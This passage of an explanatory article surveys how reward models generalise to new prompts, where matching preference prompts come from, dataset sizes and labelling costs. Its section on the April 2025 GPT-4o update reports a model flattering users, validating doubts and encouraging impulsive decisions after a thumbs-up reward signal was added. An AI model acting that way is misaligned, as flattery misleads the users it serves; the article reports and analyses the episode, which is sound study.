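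It's less clear why reward models behave like this. If they had learned the perplexity rule from their training pairs, they should follow it most closely where it had worked best in training, but the correlation between the two was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, are easier to learn during training, but they describe their evidence as weak.

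Larger models handled shifts between topics better but did no better, on average, on the shifts designed to expose misgeneralisation. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters and all belonged to the LLaMA family or its open copy, so this trend may not extend to the much larger models of 2026.

### When the prompt decides which answer is right

The reward models of 2023 are out of date, but newer ones still have trouble taking the prompt into account. *RMGAP*, the May 2026 test in which the prompt determines which of four styles is best, shows this most clearly. In one case about armed robbery, a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal answer, while a prompt about a community safety workshop for teenagers calls for a casual, longer one.

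The best of the 24 reward models picked the better answer in 70.0% of pairs. When the models had to pick the best of four answers, the highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. So a best-of-N system with four candidates would return an answer in the wrong style about half the time, even though the prompt specified the style.

The strongest scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, had these results by kind of prompt:

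| Kind of prompt | Correct in pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |

*RMGAP* checks that the answers to maths and coding problems are correct, and only their style differs, so the low scores on reasoning don't measure whether reward models can do mathematics. The differences between these answers are probably smaller and harder to detect than those between chat replies, because a proof leaves less room for style.

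Wording also affected the rankings. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and the 8-billion-parameter model ranked the four answers identically for all three versions only 58% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter language model that ranked the answers in a list was about as accurate but far less stable, giving identical rankings 16% of the time. Size alone didn't solve either problem. However, language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and real users may state their wishes less clearly or differently.

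Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for failures without deciding in advance where they would be. They collected prompts from six public benchmarks, including tests of maths, code and general knowledge, and rewrote them so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them. Various language models then wrote five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For each pairing of the ten reward models, the researchers picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most, which made 450 pairs of answers in total. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged which answer in each pair was better. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

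The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. These scores don't estimate accuracy in ordinary use, because they come from pairs on which two reward models disagreed. One of the two has to be wrong about each pair, so the average over all ten models is bound to be near 50% (it is 49.9%). The judge usually sided against the worst model in its sharpest disagreements with other models, but such disagreements may be rare. Each score also comes from only about 90 pairs.

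The way the method measures disagreement may also affect the results. It puts each reward model's scores on a common scale using the model's highest and lowest scores across all prompts. But training doesn't determine the overall score level for each prompt. If a reward model's levels vary a lot between prompts, the score differences between responses to the same prompt are squeezed into a small part of the scale, which changes which pairs count as its largest disagreements.

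Even so, the new ranking is hard to reconcile with older ones. The reward model in last place, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, ranks much higher on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard benchmark with fixed test pairs. It also judged 68.0% of pairs correctly on *RMGAP*, two points below the best model. A reward model can therefore look strong or weak on unfamiliar prompts depending on how testers choose them. A small test on prompts from the intended use is probably more useful to a developer than any public ranking.

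Current reward models fail on many new prompts in both of these 2026 tests. Neither test controls what the models had trained on, so the results can't show how much training on matching prompts would have reduced the failures.

### When the reward model trains a policy

*RewardBench 2* comes closer to a direct test of matching. It used reward models with different benchmark scores to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

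The exception was mismatched reward models, whose policies did significantly worse. One mismatch was in the prompts, where the researchers took a reward model trained only on Skywork's comparisons and used it on prompts from the preference data for Tulu 3, an openly documented family of language models. The other was in the base model, where the reward model and the policy started from different versions of Llama. The second mismatch hurt the policies more, and reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all.

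This is better evidence for matching prompts than the comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN and T0, because here the reward model itself changes. But Skywork's comparisons also differ from Tulu's in their answers and labels, so the prompts may not have caused the whole drop. The evidence also only concerns matching the reward model's prompts to those used in reinforcement learning, and both could be very different from what users ask.

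Together with the translation results, the experiment suggests that a mismatch in the answers or the model usually does more harm than a mismatch in the prompts. A team that can match only one of these should probably start by collecting comparisons between its own policy's answers. But the experiments on prompts have mostly used shifts that don't change what makes an answer good, and those shifts should do little harm anyway.

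### Which judgments carry over

Reward models carry over judgments of correctness and relevance to new kinds of prompt best, at least when the differences are large. In *GENIES*, the bad answers fail to do what the prompt asks, and in most of the ordinary shifts a reward model can detect this in a subject it never trained on. Meta's helpfulness model picked the better response in 90% of the safety pairs where one response was clearly better. This is probably because the pretrained network already represents whether a text is accurate, coherent and on topic. Comparisons of almost any kind can teach the reward model to give such text a higher score.

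By the same explanation, a reward model should also have trouble judging whether an answer follows instructions. An answer that is accurate, coherent and on topic usually follows the instructions too, so ordinary comparisons do little to teach the model to distinguish those qualities from following instructions. The difference only appears with prompts like the one offering $100, or when a user asks for three deliberately false statements for a quiz.

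Preferences about style and length carry over less well to new kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues found reward models that applied one standard to every kind of task, and some that preferred short answers where the judge wanted depth. But the reward model isn't always clearly wrong. One of their examples is a question about what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and that a Disney film staged it. The reward model preferred the shorter answer and the judge the more thorough one. Many users would prefer the shorter one too, so the developer has to find out what its own users like.

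The helpfulness model's small loss on Meta's safety prompts is weak evidence that a reward model can judge refusal boundaries (which requests a model should answer and which it should decline) without training on them. Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 47% both answers were safe and in 35% both were unsafe, so many of the labels probably reflected other qualities. The helpfulness model had also trained on safety data. *RMGAP* provides no evidence on this, because its safety prompts are harmless ones that only sound alarming, and it excludes answers that refused.

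Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of the disputed pairs and tested it on *RewardBench 2*. Its overall score rose from 56.8% to 59.9% and its maths score rose by 4.5 points, but its safety score fell by 1.6 points. They suspect that the new dataset was too small and covered too few domains. The drop is small, but it gives developers who add comparisons of one kind a reason to retest the model on other kinds, especially safety.

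The largest gap in these tests is specialist standards. None of them has doctors judging medical answers or lawyers judging contracts, and the researcher and manager in Cheng and colleagues' test are played by ChatGPT. A general reward model can probably spot a wrong dose if the base model has learned the right one. These tests don't show whether its scores would match a cardiologist's judgment of which of two correct answers is safer to give a patient.

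A few hundred examples of the target kind may be enough to repair some of these failures. Clymer and colleagues also trained reward models directly on such examples, never more than 650, to estimate what each model was capable of. Accuracy came close to 100% on most of the shifts, including many where training on other prompts had failed. Some of that accuracy may come from shortcuts in the target data, although the researchers removed the obvious ones from some datasets. On the 15 hardest shifts, standard fine-tuning on other prompts gave about a twelfth of the improvement over the perplexity rule that training on target examples gave. The pretrained models could mostly make the right distinctions, but they needed examples from the target prompts to learn which ones mattered.

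## Where can prompts that match the use case be found?

Developers can find or write prompts that resemble those in real use. The main sources differ in cost and in whose requests they contain.

| Source | Cost | Whose requests it contains | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labellers | High | People imagining what users want | Messy, personal or unexpected requests |
| Logs of a product | Collection is cheap, but filtering and labelling are not | The product's current users | New features, future users, rare dangers |
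| Public chat collections | Free to download | People who accept publication in return for free access | Most private and workplace material |
| Existing task datasets | Free | Researchers who needed tasks they could grade | Open-ended requests |
| Language models | Computing time | Nobody directly | Requests unlike the examples they start from |

The answers and labels can come from a different source than the prompts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations, had 17 other models write new answers, and paid people to compare them. A developer could do the same with its own policy's answers, so that the training answers match those the reward model will score.

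### Before a product has users

A product or feature that hasn't launched has no logs, so its developer must start from invented prompts. Logs from an older product are only a partial substitute, because people ask each system for what they think it can do, as OpenAI found with GPT-3.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta found prompts for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch in July 2024, contractors, user researchers and content specialists tested seven versions internally by chatting with them. For the next eight versions, Meta could also use real user traffic.

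Paid labellers are the traditional source of invented prompts. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the published documentation of six model families in *Decoding Alignment* and found that Anthropic's early assistant, like Llama 2, relied on annotators to make up prompts. Anthropic's annotators could raise any topic that interested them, but they all lived in the United States, more than 70% had degrees, and about 80% were 45 or younger. Someone writing prompts for pay also has no real problem to solve, so they probably won't paste in 300 lines of broken code or a rambling account of a dispute with a landlord.

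Labellers have the big advantage that they can write prompts users hardly ever send. For safety training, both companies asked them to try to provoke harmful answers. Collecting rare prompts from logs would be slow. If one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone in immediate danger, a random sample of 50,000 prompts has about a 61% chance of containing none.

Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw away a good part of the early batches. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year producing some 5,400 preference pairs in Arabic and English, grounded in Islamic ethics and law. The scholars put each question to three models and kept it only if at least one answer was unacceptable. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the prompts deliberately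 don't represent what users ask. The benefit of the pairs was also uncertain. Expert judges preferred a model trained on the scholars' demonstrations and pairs in 28.0% of judgments, and one trained on the demonstrations alone in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Language models can write prompts far more cheaply. Chalkidis reports that for Qwen 2, Alibaba tagged a large set of existing instructions, selected representative ones and had a model rewrite them as more complex versions. A developer could also describe an unreleased feature to a model and ask it for requests that users might plausibly make. Prompts written in these ways will probably be tidier than what users type, and they inherit the gaps in the instructions or description the model was given.

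Existing task datasets, like FLAN and T0, contain too few open-ended requests, but they can fill a known gap. For example, InstructGPT handled questions with false premises badly. UltraFeedback, an early public preference dataset, combined users' prompts with datasets such as FalseQA, which contains questions of this kind.

It's hard to say which mixture the leading companies use now. Chalkidis found no account of prompt selection for GPT-4 or any later OpenAI model, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 says only that its prompts are meant to cover safety policies and use cases.

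### Turning logs into a dataset

Once a product has users, its logs are the closest match to its use, but developers rarely copy them unchanged. Meta's characters generate millions of conversations, which Nie and colleagues first filter for privacy and safety. They then convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and remove prompts whose embeddings are close together. Finally, they sample the remaining prompts so that the shares of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths match either the original traffic or targets the team has set. At least 10% of the samples must be opening turns, because first impressions matter, and no character may account for more than 3% of conversations.

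Logs also miss requests that people have stopped sending, and changing how the logs are sampled can't fix this. For example, people who tried the product for tax questions, got bad answers and left no longer send those questions. A developer that trains only on recent traffic may conclude that nobody wants help with tax.

### Whom the public collections represent

WildChat is probably the most widely used public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and published the conversations. The first public version, described in *WildChat* (2024), had about 1.04 million conversations. Users didn't face the usual rate limits and, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes, needed no account.

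People who find a chatbot on a developers' site aren't typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. These are the shares of some subjects among people who were active on ten days or fewer:

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
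| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since it was attached to a search engine and nearly half its conversations were still simple factual lookups at the end of the study. A company building a writing tool might find WildChat the better match.

*Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that WildChat's way of collecting data may attract sensitive or forbidden requests. These requests could be useful for safety training because other sources have few of them. But dataset builders often remove them, as Wang and colleagues did with potentially unsafe prompts.

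Chatbot Arena's visitors come to compare models, and this affects what they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a user base that leans towards developers and submits many puzzles and maths problems. One released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A limit of 12,000 characters also keeps out long documents. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from a sample of raw single-turn traffic cut it by about 20%.

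English dominates most of these collections. French makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations released by the group behind Chatbot Arena. The French government therefore built its own arena, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The July 2026 release contains 641,277 conversation turns, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for about 32% of its topics. The site's terms forbid training on the answers of proprietary models, which is another reason to take only the prompts and generate new answers.

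### Consent and private information

WildChat's users agreed twice to have their conversations collected and published, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) warns that the conversations often contain personal or identifying information. Some of this information presumably concerns colleagues, patients or relatives who never agreed. WildChat's creators mask the personal details their software detects and redact data when users ask. But they also publish scrambled IP addresses, which could let researchers link conversations by the same person.

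Termignon and colleagues are stricter. If a language model detects personal data anywhere in a conversation, they leave the whole conversation and its votes out of the public release, which removes about 5% of conversations. The filter probably removes a larger share of medical, legal and family questions, because people explain their circumstances when they ask them. A privacy filter can therefore make a dataset less representative of real use in the areas where mistakes matter most.

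### WildReward

Conversation logs contain users' reactions as well as their prompts, so a developer might be able to train a reward model on them without paying labellers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *WILDREWARD*, using a later release of WildChat. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages by the feedback each gave on the previous answer. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Positive feedback was rare because people usually move on without comment when an answer is right.

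The full pipeline sorts reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and assigns the neutral middle level when the evidence is weak. To get more positive examples, the researchers relabeled neutral messages as positive if they were within two turns of a positive message and on a similar subject, which added about 12,310 examples. They then dropped the remaining neutral cases, leaving about 186,000 rated answers.

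Each rating applies to a single answer, so there are no pairs to compare. The reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that an answer's rating exceeds each of the first three levels on a four-level scale. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Without pairs, f(x), the prompt-only part of the reward, doesn't cancel, so the scores become more comparable across prompts. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at separating liked from disliked answers across 948 different conversations, although these came from the same collection as its training data.

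The table shows the 8-billion-parameter WildReward and five of the eight conventional reward models it was compared with. RM-Bench Hard tests whether a reward model resists misleading style and length. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on factual correctness. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench Normal | JudgeBench | PPE Human | RewardBench |
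|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 69.7 | 65.6 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 86.0 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 51.4 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 64.6 | 84.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62.8 | 63.0 | 74.2 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 47.8 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.0 | 64.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 95.1 |

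WildReward had the best scores on RM-Bench Hard and PPE Correctness, but seven of the eight conventional models beat it on RewardBench. Four of the eight also beat it at predicting human preferences, which is surprising for a reward model trained on users' own reactions. It started from a newer base model, Qwen3, than the others did, so its data may not fully explain its strengths. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, with about 40,000 carefully labelled comparisons, scored 73.7% on JudgeBench and 82.4% on RM-Bench, where WildReward-8B averages about 77% across the three difficulty levels. But Wang and colleagues' models were nearly nine times the size of WildReward-8B, so this doesn't settle whether paid labels are better.

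Users often react badly when a model declines a request, even if declining was right. The researchers used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. The corrections raised the share of sensitive prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter WildReward correctly preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, they lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts in the same safety test, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. If both mistakes count equally, the corrections raise accuracy only when more than about 29% of the prompts call for a refusal. Refusals are probably so rare in the data that a few hundred labels determine most of what the reward model learns about them.

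Peng and colleagues also built training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on data from more users were consistently better. More users bring both more varied requests and more varied judgments. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but either one supports limiting how much data comes from one person.

A lack of feedback is harder to interpret than a complaint. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers users who copy an answer, which usually means they liked it. Users who don't copy it may have disliked it or had no reason to copy anything. The paper proposes modeling a user's preference separately from the decision to give feedback.

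### Can public prompts fit a model to a leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena is both a source of prompts and a ranking that companies want to top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much training on Arena data could help by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training mix. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The paper also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

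| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. The researchers saw a risk that companies were fitting their models to the leaderboard. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the figure specifically for ArenaHard.

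The experiment tested supervised fine-tuning on Arena data in general, not the choice of prompts for a reward model. But the gain is roughly what matching should produce for a company whose users resemble Arena's. According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025), the organisers take a similar view and argue that the data helps companies serve the preferences of millions of people. For a company with different users, the gain could be irrelevant. A multiple-choice test can't show whether those users would be worse off, so the company needs a test set from its own users. Most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data, which suggests that a moderate share of matching data may be enough.

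### When user approval rewards flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings may have contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but they may not have been the only cause.

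OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

The trouble came mainly from the feedback and the weight OpenAI gave it, so it would not be a reason to avoid real users' prompts. A team can take prompts from its logs and have trained labellers compare the answers. Nie and colleagues do much the same at Meta, where trained annotators supply the main reward because users' reactions are noisy even after filtering. The team uses models that predict whether a user will keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only to help select answers for fine-tuning. Meta's overall goal was still engagement, though, and people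 may well keep talking to a character that flatters them.

### Keeping up with changing use

Prompts that match the use case can stop matching it as usage changes. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot's conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users barely changed their habits. The shift came mostly from new users who wanted different things, so a developer that sampled only its established users would have missed much of it.

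The way people use other products has changed too. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of Chatbot Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the shares of coding, maths and longer conversations also grew. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Preference datasets have lagged behind these changes. HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, left out coding and multilingual prompts. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 samples, of which 46.0% are general, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% STEM. More than 6,400 annotators worked on it, and those on the technical parts needed relevant degrees or work experience. But the coding prompts come from ShareGPT, whose conversations end in April 2023, before people routinely gave models long debugging jobs. Many of them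 are probably easier than what programmers ask for today.

Newer public data isn't always a better match. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards because so many were automated requests, such as thousands of translations from one template. Public chats also contain little of the work people now give to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Peng and colleagues removed requests that needed tools, images or outside documents, so WildReward wasn't trained on them.

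For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses requests from a company's own senior engineers, who worked with a coding assistant on bug fixes, new features and system design. A language model checks each engineer's reply for approval or complaint, and separately judges whether the engineer's verdict was fair. The second judgment could catch unfair complaints like those about refusals in WildChat. However, the engineers' requests are a poor guide to what beginners would ask. They are also harder to reuse than chat prompts, because a new policy can attempt the same task only if the developer has kept the code and tools as they were at the time.

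## How large are these datasets next to a pretraining corpus?

Even the largest public preference datasets contain well under 1% as many tokens as pretraining corpora. The difference in size is easy to misjudge because some teams report their preference data in prompts and others in comparisons, while pretraining corpora are measured in tokens.

### Prompts, comparisons and tokens

InstructGPT's reward model trained on 33,207 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each one, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt (K(K−1)/2 for K answers). The dataset therefore has between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues put the total at about ten times the number of prompts.

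Comparisons from one ranking overlap, since a labeller who puts answer A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of them holds at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits of information, about half of what independent choices on all 36 pairs could hold. Meta had its Llama 2 annotators compare only two answers at a time, mainly to collect as wide a variety of prompts as possible.

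Prompt counts can be misleading too. InstructGPT used 12,725 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 31,144 for reinforcement learning. But some of the fine-tuning prompts combined the same instruction with different sets of worked examples, so there were fewer than 12,725 distinct tasks. A long conversation can count as one prompt or several, depending on whether the labeller chooses between answers at every turn.

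Counts of the same public dataset can differ. Touvron and colleagues list 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's summarisation data and 13,333 in the data for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives 64,000 and 16,000. The count also depends on how answers are paired. UltraFeedback has four answers to each question, which allows six pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used two non-overlapping pairs per question and got about 100,000 comparisons. Using all six would have given up to 300,000 from the same labels.

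### The sizes side by side

The two largest datasets in the table below are from 2025. For WorldPM, researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University turned votes on the Stack Exchange sites into comparisons. The other, SynPref-40M, combines public preference data from more than 40 sources. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) said they believed it was the largest curated collection at the time.

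The last column gives the size of the pretraining corpus for datasets that a team built or used for particular base models. A dash marks public datasets that many teams have used with different models.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Labels from | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors | 0.3 trillion (GPT-3) |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | 166,353 comparisons | Paid annotators | – |
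| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Paid annotators | 2 trillion |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 100,000 comparisons, as paired for WorldPM | A language model | – |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 7,000 comparisons | Trained annotators | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | More than 6,400 annotators | – |
| Arena 140K | 2025 | About 140,000 votes | Visitors to Chatbot Arena | – |
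| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million comparisons | Votes by forum users | 18 trillion (Qwen2.5) |
| SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million comparisons, 26 million after curation | Mostly language models | 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) or 36 trillion (Qwen3) |

Preference datasets haven't grown steadily. HelpSteer2 came out a year after Llama 2 but is about 1/200 the size of Meta's preference dataset for Llama 2. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found that the training sets for the top reward models on a standard leaderboard ranged from 10,000 to more than 700,000 examples.

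Meta's annotators delivered 5,561 comparisons in the first weekly batch and 249,356 in the fourteenth, as Meta took on more people and they became faster. The conversations also grew longer because Meta asked for more turns. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning at 27,540. Touvron and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, so they moved the annotation effort to comparisons.

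### Working out the ratio

Llama 2 is the best case for an exact calculation, because Meta published both the number of comparisons and their average length. Its figure of 798.5 tokens per example covers the conversation and only one of the two answers. The second answer adds 234.1 tokens on average, for a total of about 1,033 tokens per comparison:

1,418,091 × 1,032.6 ≈ 1.46 billion tokens

1.46 billion / 2 trillion ≈ 0.07%

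Meta's comparisons contained about 0.07% as many tokens as the pretraining corpus. Adding the 1.5 million public comparisons Meta also gathered would raise that to about 0.12%.

For SynPref-40M and InstructGPT, the same calculation requires an assumption about length. If the average SynPref-40M comparison has 1,000 tokens, close to the Llama 2 figure, then the 26 million curated comparisons contain 26 billion tokens. InstructGPT's reward model prompts averaged 199 tokens, and the labellers' own answers to customer prompts averaged 88. If the ranked answers also averaged about 88 tokens, the whole dataset had between 18 and 33 million tokens.

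| Dataset | Tokens in the comparisons | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 18–33 million (estimate) | 300 billion | About 0.01% |
| Llama 2 | 1.46 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07% |
| WorldPM, with Qwen2.5 | About 30 billion | 18 trillion | 0.17% |
| SynPref-40M after curation, with Llama 3.1 | 26 billion (estimate) | 15 trillion | 0.17% |
| SynPref-40M after curation, with Qwen3 | 26 billion (estimate) | 36 trillion | 0.07% |

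The assumed length of each comparison affects these datasets' sizes, but they remain small next to a pretraining corpus. WorldPM's comparisons average about 2,000 tokens. At that length, SynPref's curated comparisons would equal 0.35% of Llama 3.1's corpus, and all 40 million, including those the researchers discarded, would equal about 0.5%.

The curated SynPref set has 18 times as many comparisons as Llama 2's preference data, but pretraining corpora also grew a lot over the same period. The gap between preference data and pretraining data therefore narrowed by a factor of a little more than two if the newer corpus is Llama 3.1's, and not at all if it is Qwen3's.

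Counting tokens also overstates how much training signal preference data provides relative to pretraining data. In pretraining, the model learns from predicting every token, while a comparison may contain 1,000 tokens but has only one label. Llama 2 had one preference label for every 1.4 million pretraining tokens.

### Human labels and machine labels

Most of the recent growth comes from machine-labelled data. Liu and colleagues put every pair that originally had a human label into the first stage of their curation, which handled fewer than a million pairs in total. They used language models and reward models to choose which labels to keep for the tens of millions of other pairs. Language models also wrote the prompt, the answers or both in more than 99% of the full dataset.

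SynPref-40M therefore has fewer human-labelled comparisons than Meta collected for Llama 2 two years earlier. At 1,000 tokens each, a million comparisons would be less than 0.01% of Llama 3.1's pretraining corpus, about a tenth of the corresponding share for Llama 2. In these public examples, the gap between preference data and pretraining data has widened if we count only labels from people asked to compare two answers.

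WorldPM is harder to classify. People wrote the answers and voted on them, but nobody asked the voters to compare two particular answers. WorldPM paired answers to the same question at random and treated the one with the higher total of upvotes minus downvotes as preferred. If these count as human labels, the human-labelled share has more than doubled since Llama 2. They are a different kind of label, however, and an answer posted a day late may have few votes because few people saw it.

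Public datasets may also be a poor guide to what the leading companies have. Lambert describes the HelpSteer sets as the largest human preference datasets released for models in recent years, and says the balance of human and machine labels behind the latest models is unknown. Companies with popular chatbots can ask users to choose between two answers, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT, so their private collections could be far larger than anything in the table.

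### What a comparison costs

For SynPref-40M, each human annotation took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. At that rate, the total is about 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, costing at most about $80,000.

Most developers will probably pay more. Some of the paper's authors did part of the labelling without pay. The annotators could also use search engines and language models, and the team saved a lot of time by having language models check many of the objective questions in advance. A comparison that takes a doctor five minutes at $120 an hour costs $10 before overheads.

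Buying from a data company is a larger commitment. In Lambert's example of a six-week, $500,000 contract, the vendor delivers a batch each week. The buyer uses the first batches to correct the instructions and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Each usable comparison would cost $1 if the buyer could keep 500,000 of them, but $10 if the buyer could keep only 50,000.

Timing adds to the expense. Buyers have to book labellers for maths and code weeks in advance and can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready, so they may end up paying for comparisons between answers from a model they no longer want to use. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

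Preference data also goes out of date faster than pretraining text. An encyclopedia article is just as usable for pretraining the next model, but a developer that wants on-policy answers has to pay for new comparisons as the policy improves. Meta did this for Llama 2. It also found that as its model got better, annotators more often marked the two answers as nearly equal, so later labels tended to record weaker preferences.

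### Why pretraining text needs no labels

Pretraining text already contains the words the model has to predict. If a web page includes the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", the model can be given the first five words and its prediction of the sixth compared with the page. Developers pay to collect and filter the text, and pay a great deal for computing power, but they don't need a person to judge each sentence. Two answers to a question about tax law come with no such check, so someone has to judge which is better.

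Human labelling at pretraining scale would be impractical. To match Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, Meta would have needed about 1.9 billion comparisons as long as those it collected. At $0.70 each, they would cost nearly $1.4 billion. Even at the pace of Meta's busiest week, collecting them would take almost 150 years.

That leaves labels that people have already produced for another purpose, and labels from machines. Forum votes cost a researcher almost nothing, but their supply is limited. Wang and colleagues collected as many comparisons as they could from Stack Exchange and got 15 million, which is still modest by the standards of pretraining. They suggest that other forums and social media could supply more.

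Machine labels are easier to produce in bulk, but they also cost money. Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive, and unnecessary, to have language models relabel their whole collection, so they first filtered it with their reward model. If the reward model gave the existing label a probability above 50%, they could keep the pair. They used language models to judge the answers again only where the reward model disagreed with the label.

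## Why can so little preference data be enough?

During pretraining, the network learns much of what makes an answer good, because predicting the next token well depends on features such as whether a claim fits what other texts say and whether a paragraph answers the question above it. Preference comparisons mainly determine which of these features raise the score, and by how much. That takes far fewer examples than learning the features themselves.

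### Features that pretraining has already built

In the simplest kind of reward model, developers freeze the pretrained network and train only the added layer. The score is then a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁h₁(x, y) + w₂h₂(x, y) + … + w_d h_d(x, y)

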